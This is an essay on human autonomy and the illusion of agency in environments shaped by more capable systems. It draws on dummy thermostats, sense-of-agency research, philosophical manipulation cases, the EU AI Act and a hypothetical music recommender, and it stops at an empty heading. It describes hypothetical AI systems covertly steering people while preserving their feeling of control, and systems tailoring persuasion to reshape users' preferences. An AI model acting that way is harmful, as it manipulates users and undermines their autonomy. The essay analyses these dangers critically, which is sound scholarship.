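# Human autonomy and the illusion of agency in environments shaped by a more capable system

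## What it means to be in control, and how the feeling can mislead

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. Psychologists have reason to doubt most people's assumption that they would notice losing it, because a person's feeling of agency or control can fairly easily fail to match the control they have. Such a mismatched feeling is called an illusion of agency. The possibility of this illusion matters more as people come to rely on systems that have more information than they do, predict their behavior well and arrange their choices.

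The physicist Max Tegmark imagined an extreme case in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), which sets out twelve possible futures for humanity and AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found. In the protector god scenario, an almost omniscient and omnipotent AI maximises human happiness. It intervenes only in ways that preserve people's "feeling of control of our own destiny", and it hides so well that many people doubt it exists. In two other scenarios, the AI has about as much power, but what people know and feel is different. Under the benevolent dictator, everybody knows that the AI runs society, and most people approve. Under the zookeeper, the AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

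The protector god's people are happy, they make plans, and as far as they can tell the plans succeed or fail through their own efforts. If a life is only as good as it feels from the inside, they lack nothing. Anyone who thinks they do lack something has to say what it is, which is harder than it looks because the AI is required only to preserve their feeling of control. It could do that by diverting one asteroid a century and leaving everything else to people, or by deciding every election and every marriage without anyone noticing, and the two worlds would feel the same to live in.

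### Autonomy, control and the sense of agency

Control is the power to change an outcome by choosing differently. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action or its effect, whether or not one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether a person's desires are independent and authentic, from freedom, which concerns the ability to act on them. Preference shaping, which means changing what a person wants rather than what the person can get, therefore bears on autonomy even when it leaves control unchanged.

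A dummy thermostat can give someone a sense of agency without any control. ACHR News (2003), a trade paper for the heating and cooling industry, collected stories from people who had fitted them. Greg Perakes, an instructor in Tennessee, recalled a shop employee who always complained of the heat. He and his colleagues gave her a thermostat with a real air line running to it, but its outlet tube ended inside a steel beam. When she turned the dial, she heard air hiss, "felt in control", and never complained again. Her dial was a placebo control, a device that appears to work but has no effect.

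People can also have control without feeling it. If the thermostat works silently and the room takes an hour to cool, a worker might conclude that it is fake. If the dial is locked and she knows it, she can't get the cooler room she wants, but the wish is still her own, so she is autonomous with respect to it. Now suppose the dial works, and she sets it low because her employer, to save on heating, has spent a year feeding her misleading articles about the dangers of warm rooms. She has control and feels it, but her autonomy is in doubt. Not all influence on her preferences threatens her autonomy, though. A colleague who lends her a good jumper may also change the temperature she prefers, and nobody would call her less self-governing for it.

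Nobody seems to know how common dummy thermostats are. In an informal survey on the ACHR News website, 51 of 70 respondents said they had installed one, but people who choose to answer such a question are not a random sample. Workplace Fairness, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says one specialist estimated that 90 percent of office thermostats are fake, while another estimated 2 percent.

### Why the feeling misleads

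In *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (2016), Moore explains that the brain constructs the sense of agency from cues, and describes the two main theories of how it does so. According to the comparator model, the motor system uses a copy of its own command to predict the effects of a movement, then compares the prediction with sensory feedback. The feeling of agency arises if the two match and is lost if they don't. The psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation holds that people feel they caused an action if their conscious intention came before it, fitted it and was the only plausible cause they were aware of. Moore favours a combination in which the brain draws on several sources and gives more weight to the more reliable ones.

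On each of these accounts, the employee could feel in control even if the dial did not change the temperature. She wanted to be cooler, turned the dial, and heard the hiss when she expected it. She may also have cooled down on her own. ACHR News suggests that part of the effect is ordinary temperature regulation. A person who feels hot will sweat, get a cold drink, feel better and credit the dial.

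Moore's other examples include pedestrian crossing buttons in New York, most of which do nothing, and St. Louis cab drivers who threw dice harder when they needed high numbers. He also points out that this loose sense of agency is useful. People feel in control of a keyboard even though they cannot see the long chain of causes between the key and the letter on the screen, and a stricter sense would make modern tools feel alien.

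People can also feel less in control than they are. Wegner and his colleague Thalia Wheatley had each participant move a cursor together with a confederate of the experimenters, both with their hands on one mouse, and then rate each stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"). *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* reports that when the confederate left the stopping entirely to the participants, their average rating was 56. Some uncertainty is natural with two people's hands on the mouse, but these participants did have control and reported it only weakly.

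A more serious limitation is what the sense of agency evolved to detect. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, observe that it distinguishes moving one's own arm from having someone else move it, mostly on a timescale of about a second. It cannot reveal whether another agent has planted a goal, because any goal a person adopts feels like their own, and so does the action that follows. Mitelut and colleagues conclude that many interactions with an AI system could reduce a person's real power over the world while leaving their experience of agency intact. They infer this from how the mechanism works, and no one has yet observed it at the scale they have in mind, but the gap between feeling in control and being in control is real. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, divides the feeling into three levels (forming a decision,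 making a movement and causing an effect) and finds that researchers have concentrated on effects and almost entirely neglected decisions. On Kong's account, generative AI acts on people at the level of decisions.

### Four questions to ask of any case

Since the feeling cannot settle whether someone is in control, something else has to. Four questions cover most of the ground:

1. Would the outcome have differed had the person chosen differently?
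2. Who selected the options?
3. Where did the person's preferences come from?
4. Could someone override the choice, and could the person resist?

A person controls an outcome if it would have been different had they acted differently, so they can control one outcome without controlling another. The shop employee's dial controlled the hiss but not the temperature. Similarly, the protector god's people presumably decide what they have for breakfast, but that does not mean they decide whether there is a war.

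A person can pass that test completely and still end up where somebody else intended, so it matters who selected the options. Agenda control means steering an outcome by deciding which options the chooser sees. Suppose a system wants to let the second of three flats and knows that someone prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. It only has to leave the first off the list, and the person will freely choose the second. Mitelut and colleagues describe a slower version, in which an assistant that helps a person select actions removes possibilities from consideration one by one until a single choice dominates. Money, habit and geography also limit everyone's options, but they don't do so in order to produce a particular choice.

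It is harder still to decide whether a person's preferences are her own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), everything people do is a response to circumstances they did not control. Some influences still undermine a person's authority over her own actions, but philosophers disagree about what distinguishes these influences from the rest, and therefore about which preferences count as a person's own. The encyclopedia's entry on moral and political autonomy separates ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody attains, from basic autonomy, which most adults must turn out to have because responsibility and protection from paternalism depend on it. A standard that every upbringing fails is therefore too strict. The difficulty also affects what it means to serve people well. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), satisfying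 a preference that a system has induced is not equivalent to the flourishing that comes with an informed and revisable commitment.

The ability to override or resist a system depends on knowing that there is something to resist. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* asks that people be able to refuse or exit. It also asks that they take part in governing the systems that structure their choices, a demand the four questions do not quite capture. One person can leave a system, but changing its rules usually takes many people acting together.

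For the protector god's people, only this last question has a clear answer. The AI could override anything they do, and they could not resist a power they doubt exists. The other answers depend on how the AI uses its power, which the scenario leaves open. An AI that maximises happiness might even do so by adjusting what people want, as long as they still felt in charge. The benevolent dictator's subjects are probably no better able to resist by force, but they can at least argue about their ruler. Philosophers call living under this kind of power domination, and they dispute whether it takes freedom away even when the power is never used. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) considers why living under a friendly super-AI "might not be so bad".

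### What a capability gap adds

Parents choose a child's options and shape the child's tastes, advertisers try to change what people want, and states can override almost anyone. If people can still be autonomous under these influences, the reason to worry about a machine that does the same is the capability gap, which is the difference in knowledge, prediction and planning between a system and the people it affects.

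In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) studied a trick in which a magician lays four cards face down in a row and asks a spectator to push one forward. The third card from the spectator's left is the easiest to reach, and 52% of participants chose it, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Participants were unaware of this pattern. They had control in the plain sense, since pushing another card would have selected that card instead. The magician could predict their choice about half the time from a single fact about how people reach across a table. A system with a long record of one person's choices would have far more information to predict from.

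Predicting a person's choices does not by itself remove their agency. Prediction becomes a means of steering when the predictor can also act on it, by arranging the options or influencing what the person wants. Mitelut and colleagues propose a test in which an AI system that predicts a person's choices with, for example, more than 30% accuracy could be said to preempt that person's agency. That threshold cannot be right as it stands, because anyone who bet on the third card every time would meet it, and a friend who can guess someone's lunch order has not reduced that person's agency.

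The gap also allows influence to be tailored to the individual. Advertising and propaganda have to appeal broadly, but *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a model that has learned one user's values, biases and vulnerabilities could choose the arguments and framings most likely to overcome that user's resistance. This could amount to manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, though its exact definition is disputed. The paper also describes a slower process it calls preference laundering, in which the system's objectives gradually become the user's own wishes, so that the system can truthfully claim to be serving those wishes. These claims are about what such a system could do, and measurement is needed to establish how much any existing system does it.

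Finally, such steering is hard to detect. Other people can't object to a message written for one person, as they could to a public poster, because they don't see it. People also have trouble noticing slow changes in themselves. The closest ordinary parallel is the influence of parents, who know their child as an individual and understand more than the child does. Their influence is tolerable partly because the child catches up with them and can then look back and reject what they taught. People have no guarantee of catching up with a more capable system, and may fall further behind.

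The card trick worked less well when Pailhès and Kuhn explicitly told people that they were making a decision, which is somewhat encouraging. But such a reminder may not help much against a system that could anticipate it.

### Which evidence can answer which question

We can settle what control is by argument. For example, we can show that feeling in control is not enough, or that someone choosing from a rigged list can still have control over the items on it. But whether people notice when they lack control, and whether they mind, are factual questions that argument can't answer.

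Laboratory experiments are best at showing whether the outcome would have differed if the participant had acted differently, because the experimenters built the apparatus and can compare what the button does with what the participant reports. The reports are the weak point because, as Kong notes, direct questions about agency and indirect measures, such as how people perceive time, often give results that do not correlate.

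A researcher usually needs access to the system itself to learn who selected the options, because the person choosing cannot see what the system left out. An unused power to override is harder to detect because it leaves no trace in anybody's behaviour. To find it, the researcher has to look at who holds the switch or the key to the thermostat.

Judging how a system affects a person's preferences requires a comparison with what the person would have wanted otherwise. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) formalizes this comparison by measuring the distance between the preferences a person would be expected to develop under a given system and those expected under a reference system. It limits the distance covered in any one step, and also the total over time, because many small steps can add up to a large one. It assumes that preference change is natural and that the problem is large or rapid shifts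 driven by the system. The distances can be estimated from data, at least roughly, but the reference point can't be, so someone has to argue for one. *Constructive Alignment* says it depends on culture and stage of development.

The thermostat stories are suggestive but weak evidence about whether people mind. In one office, according to ACHR News, a working system already held the temperature to within a degree or two, but requests for adjustment kept coming until the engineers put up a dummy beside the real thermostat and gave the floor manager the key. The calls then stopped, perhaps because people were content, or perhaps because they had nothing left to ask for. The stories also come from the people who played the trick. Dan Int-Hout, an engineer, thought dummies could sometimes placate chronic complainers, but he warned that "sooner or later they figure it out." He also warned that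 a complaint may signal a real fault, such as cold air pooling at floor level, which a dummy doesn't fix.

Two managers at a thermostat manufacturer told the paper that the building's owner must know about any dummy thermostat, but neither said the same about the people in the room. Telling those people would stop the dummy from working. A hidden AI presents the same difficulty on a larger scale, because nobody can ask its beneficiaries whether they accept the arrangement without ending it. A survey can describe the protector god scenario to people who do not live in it and count how many would agree to it, but this measures advance consent to an illusion they have not yet lived with.

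## Philosophical arguments about where preferences come from

Suppose the builders of a protector god spent a year shaping what people want, then asked everyone's permission to switch it on. A large vote in favour might show only that the shaping had worked. The vote would count for more if the wishes behind it really belonged to the voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of autonomy rules out motives that are the product of "manipulative or distorting external forces", but philosophers disagree about whether it should. Some think a motive is a person's own if she accepts it as her own in the right way, wherever it came from. Others think a bad enough origin can prevent it from being her own.

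### Endorsing a desire

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) gives the best-known account of what makes a desire one's own. People have first-order desires to do things, such as smoke, and second-order desires to have or not have other desires, as when a smoker wishes he didn't want to smoke. Frankfurt focuses mainly on what he calls second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves a person to act.

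Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. He can therefore meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The wanton addict does not care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. His will is not free, because he would act on the craving whether or not he approved of it. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, since he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him.

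Gerald Dworkin applied a similar idea to autonomy in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). He defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. The emphasis on the capacity for change, rather than on approval alone, avoids the odd result that an unwilling addict could become autonomous just by giving up his objections. Dworkin also required "procedural independence", meaning that nobody has subverted the person's reflection through hypnosis, deception, or similar means.

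A desire about a desire is only another desire, so it seems to need approval from a third level, and so on without end. Frankfurt replies that a decisive commitment stops the series. If a man wholeheartedly wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he can properly say that no further question arises. Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction instead, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards one's motives. Gary Watson appeals to what the person judges valuable, and Michael Bratman to the policies she has adopted.

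On all of these structural accounts, whether a desire is someone's own depends on how her mind is arranged now. Satisfaction seems an especially easy standard for an outside influence to meet, since the influence only has to stop the desire from bothering her, without giving her any reason to approve of it.

### When the endorsement is planted too

Alfred Mele devised a case to show what structural accounts leave out. *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (Matheson, 2018) quotes a version in which Ann is a philosopher who works tirelessly, while her equally talented colleague Beth enjoys other pursuits more and does only as much as she must. Their dean wants more from Beth and has a team of psychologists find out what motivates Ann. Neuroscientists then implant Ann's hierarchy of values in Beth and erase everything that competes with it. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully supports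 her way of life when she reflects critically on it.

Beth passes Frankfurt's test as easily as Ann does. Matheson points out that we can also stipulate that she meets any other conditions accounts of this kind require, such as responding to reasons, acting in keeping with her new character and having no irresistible desires. If her devotion to work is not her own, that must be because of how she acquired it.

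Frankfurt accepted that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, then as far as responsibility goes "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). In a footnote to his 1971 paper, he had already considered a willing addict whom someone else deliberately made an addict. He suggests that both people may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light going on.

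That is plausible as a claim about responsibility. If Beth, in her new zeal, humiliated a lazy student, it would be odd to blame only the dean. But being responsible for one's actions is different from governing one's life. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) reports John Martin Fischer's proposal that people who balk at such cases are responding to the victim's loss of autonomy, which responsibility does not require. Frankfurt would not have accepted this proposal, because he held that the origin of a choice makes no difference to how autonomous it is either. Fischer's view still seems better, because Beth may be to blame for what she does now even though she has lost the life she had chosen.

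Mele thinks a person's history can also remove responsibility. One of his examples, which De Marco and Cyr retell, is Sweet Sally, one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a killer who worked to become wholeheartedly cruel. Sally wakes with a surprising desire to kill her neighbour, reflects on it, finds that it fits her new values perfectly and acts on it. Many people judge Chuck responsible for his killing but not Sally for hers, though their motives are much the same.

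Mele draws from such cases three conditions that are together enough to remove responsibility for an action. First, the person was responsible for her long-standing values, and they ruled out even wanting to do such a thing. Second, recent manipulation without her consent suddenly and radically changed those values. Third, her new values leave her unable to do otherwise, or any ability she has to do otherwise comes only from values the manipulators gave her. These conditions are narrow, and a change that takes a year falls outside them, though it might still remove responsibility under other conditions.

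Slow changes may even be harder to object to on structural grounds. Sally is surprised by her new desire. *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr, 2019) retells the case with Beth, a student who is surprised to find that she suddenly wants to skip a camping trip and study. A gradual change would not give the warning that surprise does. Frankfurt further required only that a person's desires be fairly well integrated with the rest of her mind, and a desire that grows over a year has plenty of time to become integrated.

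But implanting an attitude does not always seem to matter. Mele also imagines Phil, a generous man who has believed for years, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Few readers would deny him credit because of the surgery. Sally's case is probably different because her new values displaced something she cared about and would have acted on, whereas Phil does what he would have done anyway.

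### Learning how a desire arose

John Christman argues that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how she responds, or would respond, to the way it developed. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a desire is her own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asks instead whether she would feel alienated from a trait if she reflected on how she came to have it. Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, calls the conditions for authentic endorsement "rather stringent" and excludes endorsement that arises where something effectively prevents reflection.

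A desire can pass this test even if its origin was kept secret. Somebody who never learns that her love of gardening came from her grandmother's careful encouragement would probably be touched to find out, so the love is her own. The old Beth would have been horrified to learn what the dean was planning. But it is the new Beth who would receive the news, and she has Ann's values. Since she now cares about little except her work, she may be grateful to the dean.

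A sufficiently capable system might bring about the same result without surgery. It could shift a woman's political priorities over several years while also making her more relaxed about this sort of influence, perhaps by introducing her to witty, reasonable people who find the worry old-fashioned. If it then showed her a complete log of what it had done, she could read it carefully, understand it and not mind. Nothing would have prevented her from reflecting, and she might reason as well as ever, but the system would have changed what she objects to.

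We could let a person's earlier self decide whether her new values are autonomous. That test could rule out changes caused by the system, but it would also rule out religious conversion and growing out of a prejudice. We could instead judge her new values by standards that don't depend on her. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes theories on which an autonomous person must be able to revise her values when they fall short of some objective standard. But then somebody has to say which values are reasonable, and we should be reluctant to leave that decision to others in a theory of self-government.

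In his later work, Christman already offers a more promising repair, requiring that the lack of alienation hold up across a variety of conditions. These should include conditions the system did not arrange, such as a few months without it or long conversations with friends who don't use it. If the woman's calm disappears under those conditions, it was poor evidence that the priorities were hers. This repair fails if the system shapes every setting she could go to. We could then learn almost nothing from her reaction to the log, and we would have to look at what the system did.

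### Pereboom's four cases

Upbringing also gives people values before they can judge them, so Beth may not differ deeply from everybody else. The most discussed argument of this kind is Derk Pereboom's argument against compatibilism, which he defends in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*. Compatibilism is the view that people can be morally responsible even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future.

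In each of the four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He also meets four conditions that compatibilists have proposed: he acts in character and not from an irresistible desire, his desire to kill conforms to his second-order desires, he would have decided differently in some situations where he had different reasons, and he can regulate his behaviour by moral reasons.

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states by remote control. Just before he begins to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise.
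2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to weigh reasons in a way that is often, though not always, egoistic. They cannot control him directly afterwards.
3. Plum is an ordinary human being whose home and community trained him to be exactly as egoistic, at an age when he was too young to prevent it.
4. Plum grew up in normal circumstances in a world where determinism is true, and he is again exactly as egoistic.

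Pereboom expects readers to judge that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next makes Plum responsible. The delay in Case 2 between the programming and the murder does not seem to matter, and the training in Case 3 is just a less strange cause than programming. If he is right, Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

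In older versions of Case 1, the neuroscientists produced Plum's every mental state from moment to moment, and critics objected that this left Plum hardly an agent at all. In Pereboom's current version, they press a button that makes Plum more egoistic. Pereboom compares this to a bad smell or disappointing news, which can make people behave worse without making their actions any less their own. The neuroscientists calculate that 15 units of egoism will guarantee that Plum commits the murder, but he would have needed 16 if a good journal had just accepted his paper.

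One reply accepts that the four cases are alike, but reasons from Case 4 back to Case 1. In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary adult, capable of remorse, pride and gratitude. McKenna (2014) argues in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* that readers who are undecided about determinism should not find it clear that Plum lacks responsibility. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any way that matters, it isn't clear in Case 1 either. McKenna calls this a hard-line reply because it resists the natural reaction that the button removes Plum's responsibility. He claims only that Plum may be responsible in Case 1, whereas Frankfurt's view implies that Plum is.

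A soft-line reply accepts that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and looks for a difference between the cases. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that Plum's decision in Case 1 is not his own intentional action, because the causal chain leading to it includes the intentions of people who can guarantee the outcome. He compares it to Christopher Peacocke's thought experiment about a neurophysiologist who reads someone's intentions and decides to produce the exact movements needed to carry them out. The person's body moves as intended only because the neurophysiologist chooses to cooperate. In Case 4, Plum's decision has ordinary causes that don't depend on anyone else making such a choice, so his agency is intact.

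Buckareff's argument deals only with direct manipulation, so Pereboom could start again from Case 2. De Marco and Cyr identify this as a general weakness of soft-line replies. Someone can probably construct a new victim who meets whatever condition a reply says the original victim fails to meet. They also describe Natalie, whom a freak electromagnetic storm changes in much the same way as Sally was changed. If Natalie is not responsible for what she does the next day, control by another person cannot be the whole problem.

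Neither reply settles the matter, but one detail of the exchange is useful for thinking about real systems. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggested to Pereboom that readers probably imagine the neuroscientists raising the dose if Plum proved kinder than expected. Ordinary causes would not adjust to compensate. Pereboom responded by stipulating that the equipment cannot produce more than 15 units, which makes Case 1 more like Case 4 and repairs his argument about determinism.

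A system that pursues a target over months and measures its progress may have no such limit. When one approach fails, it can try another. The person's resistance then affects how she acquires the preference but not whether she does, so she has lost some control over what she comes to want.

### If everything shapes preferences

All preferences are shaped by something, and some object on this basis that a machine's influence is nothing special. Most theories of autonomy can accept the premise. Baumann (2008) notes that even Frankfurt's and Mele's accounts, which say nothing about society, are in principle compatible with the idea that social relations make people who they are. An influence can also bypass a person's judgement without taking away her autonomy. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* observes that many everyday influences may bypass judgement, and that philosophers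 who object to this don't have to say that it always removes responsibility.

The influences that shape preferences differ in important ways. A rainy childhood may make someone fond of reading, but the weather would have been the same if she had preferred football. It matters whether an influence adjusts to overcome resistance, whether it gives the person anything she could assess, and what it replaces. These differences are matters of degree, and they don't line up neatly with the difference between humans and machines. By these criteria, a religious sect that watches its members for doubts and responds to each one individually is worse than a radio station run by software.

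### Wanting only what is available

Preferences can also adjust to circumstances without anyone steering them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive if they shrink to fit what is available through a process the person is unaware of. Training oneself to want what is possible, as the Stoics recommended, is different because it is deliberate.

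Elster suggests telling adaptation from learning by looking at what happens to a preference when the options change back. Someone who has learned from living in both the country and the city that she prefers the city should still prefer it after moving back to the country. If her preference switches every time she moves, it is probably adaptive.

Structural accounts have difficulty with the fox, who is content not to want the grapes, and more difficulty when somebody else arranges the contentment. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, the founder of a community says its members can do whatever they want, but have learned since childhood to want only what they can have. Robert Kane, in a passage that McKenna quotes, calls this covert nonconstraining control. Kane says the members have the wills they want to have, but their purposes come from their conditioners. A system that controlled both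 what people could get and what they wanted could satisfy them completely while offering very little.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that autonomy depends on a person's circumstances as well as their mind. It requires appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He gives two examples of an inadequate range. A man trapped in a pit has enough to eat and can decide when to sleep or whether to scratch his ear, but he has nothing important to decide. A woman hunted by a fierce animal on an island makes only important decisions, all of them about staying alive. An adequate range includes both large and small choices and lets people use different abilities. By this standard, being able to choose among ten thousand similar songs may add little to a person's autonomy, because the choices are all minor, like those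 of the man in the pit.

Raz's condition of independence covers influences that leave a person's options unchanged but corrupt how they form preferences or reach decisions. To apply it, we need to know which influences are manipulative.

### What counts as manipulation

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's decision-making, typically by exploiting her vulnerabilities. This explains why manipulation often fails once it is exposed, since a person who knows what is happening can allow for it. The definition fits covertly targeted advertising well, but it fits less well when the influence is obvious. For example, a man who sulks every time his wife wants to see her friends may be manipulating her even if she sees exactly what he is doing and stays at home anyway.

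In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle defines manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do. People's beliefs, desires and emotions can meet or fall short of certain standards. Beliefs should fit the evidence, for example, and fear should fit the danger. On Noggle's account, someone acts manipulatively if he tries to make another person fall short of those standards as the influencer understands them. An advertiser who stirs up a fear he considers groundless is therefore manipulating people, but a man who frightens a friend about a danger he believes in is not, even if he is mistaken. This definition is hard to apply to software, which may have no view about what anybody ought to fear. Its designers have such views, but they may have built it only to increase sales and not know how it does so.

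In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2021), Michael Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who wants to have some effect on a person and is indifferent to whether the method reveals to her the reasons she has. The manipulator need not be secretive or want to lead her astray. This definition fits a system that selects messages purely by their results, since it will use good arguments only if they work best. The definition may be too broad, though. A supermarket that plays slow music to keep customers in the aisles is just as indifferent to their reasons, and not everybody would call that manipulation.

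European law bans much less than these definitions cover. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 and applicable since February 2025, concerns AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must also lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

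Recital 29 of the Act explains that these techniques include some that people are aware of but cannot resist. The harm does not have to be intentional. Common and lawful advertising practices do not count as harmful manipulation in themselves. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 similarly distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's ability to decide for themselves.

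The article's wording applies more easily to a distorted decision than to a changed preference. Someone who has come to want an expensive watch can buy it with full knowledge of it. Even if a system had spent a year producing that desire, a regulator might find it hard to show that anything had impaired the buyer's ability to make an informed decision.

### A year with a music recommender

Mara, a hypothetical listener, mostly plays jazz albums from beginning to end in January. Her music service recommends whatever it predicts will keep her listening longest. Quiet piano pieces keep her listening while she works, so the service offers a few more each week. By December she plays little else. She says she loves the piano music. Her old albums are still in the catalogue, but she finds them tiring. She knows that the service makes recommendations, but not that it has gradually been changing what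 it offers her.

| Account | What decides the case | Verdict on Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether she wants to be moved by this taste | The taste is her own |
| Dworkin | Whether she can reflect on the taste and change it | Her own, unless the service undermined her reflection |
| Mele | Whether manipulation suddenly replaced her values | The change was too slow for his conditions to apply |
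| Christman | Whether learning its history would alienate her from it | Open until we know how she would react |
| Elster | Whether the taste shrank to fit what was available | Not adaptive, since the jazz was still available |
| Raz | Her abilities, options and independence | Autonomous, unless the service manipulated her |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Whether a hidden influence subverted her decisions | Manipulation, if it exploited her inattention at work |
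| Noggle | Whether anyone tried to lead her away from good standards | Probably not manipulation, if the designers only wanted her to listen longer |
| Klenk | Whether the service was indifferent to showing her reasons | Manipulation |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Whether impaired decisions led to significant harm | Not banned |

Pereboom's argument is about blame, but a similar challenge can be put to anyone who objects to the service. They would have to explain how it differs from an older sister who practises the piano every evening, since Mara might come to love the music that way too, without ever deciding to. A hard-liner could say that the two tastes are equally hers. A soft-liner could reply that the sister does not choose each piece by what kept Mara listening the day before. The sister may also want Mara to hear what is good in the music, in which case her influence is not manipulation under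 Klenk's definition. If she did keep a record of Mara's listening and choose pieces only to hold her attention, most of the difference would disappear.

Now suppose Mara reads the service's log. She might still love the music and want to go on loving it, but feel that the service has used her. For Frankfurt, the taste remains hers as long as she endorses it. Christman would need to know whether she resents only the company or has also started to find the taste foreign. If she isn't bothered, both can agree that the taste is hers, although it would be worth asking her again after a month without the service.

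If the service had removed the jazz from its catalogue in March and Mara had soon lost interest in it, Elster would have reason to suspect sour grapes. The service could test this by restoring the albums and seeing whether she went back to them. Frankfurt's verdict would be the same either way, because he asks only how she regards the taste she has.

By Noggle's definition, whether Mara is being manipulated depends on what the company's managers think and intend. Suppose they promote the piano pieces because of the lower royalties, find the pieces dull, and hope she won't notice. They would then be manipulating her, even though she hears the same songs in the same order.

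A court is very unlikely to find significant harm in any of these versions. If a betting app used the same method to move a customer from small weekly bets to ruinous daily ones, Article 5(1)(a) might well apply, provided the app had appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision. But if he endorsed his desire to gamble as wholeheartedly as the willing addict endorses his desire for the drug, Frankfurt would still have to count the desire to gamble as the customer's own.

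## Philosophical arguments about power that is never used

The threats to autonomy discussed so far all involve somebody doing something, such as implanting values or recommending a few more piano pieces each week. Suppose instead that a woman acts on wishes that are her own by any test and gets what she wants, and nobody interferes, though someone standing by could have stopped her. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues that such a bystander makes no difference to what a person is responsible for. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a master who never interferes still makes his slave unfree.

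### The intervener who never intervenes

Frankfurt argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In his first example, Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that, and he does it. If he was so terrified that he forgot his earlier decision, he is not responsible. If he acted on that decision and the threat did not influence him, he is responsible, even though he would have given in to the threat had he decided differently.

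Someone might object that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore offers a second case, in which Black wants Jones to do something but prefers not to reveal his involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide differently, he will force the decision he wants, using a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. He can predict the decision because, for instance, Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. But Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

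Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse him, or to deny him praise, because everything happened just as it would have without Black. He concludes that being unable to do otherwise excuses people only when it is the sole reason they acted.

Some defenders of the principle argue that Jones still had an alternative, because he could have begun to decide the other way and shown the twitch that would have made Black step in. Frankfurt grants that it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because Black makes him, but an involuntary twitch seems too slight to determine whether Jones is guilty.

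Levy, in *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, raises a deeper doubt by imagining interveners who stand ready to help. Suppose a woman's fear of deep water would stop her from reaching a drowning child, but a hidden surgeon will calm the fear as soon as she tries. She apparently can save the child, even if she never tries and the surgeon never acts. If an unused helper can give someone an ability, an unused intervener like Frankfurt's Black may take one away, perhaps one that responsibility requires. Cova replies in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* that Frankfurt's case can be used against the principle of alternative possibilities in two ways, and that Levy's argument blocks only one.

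### The kind master

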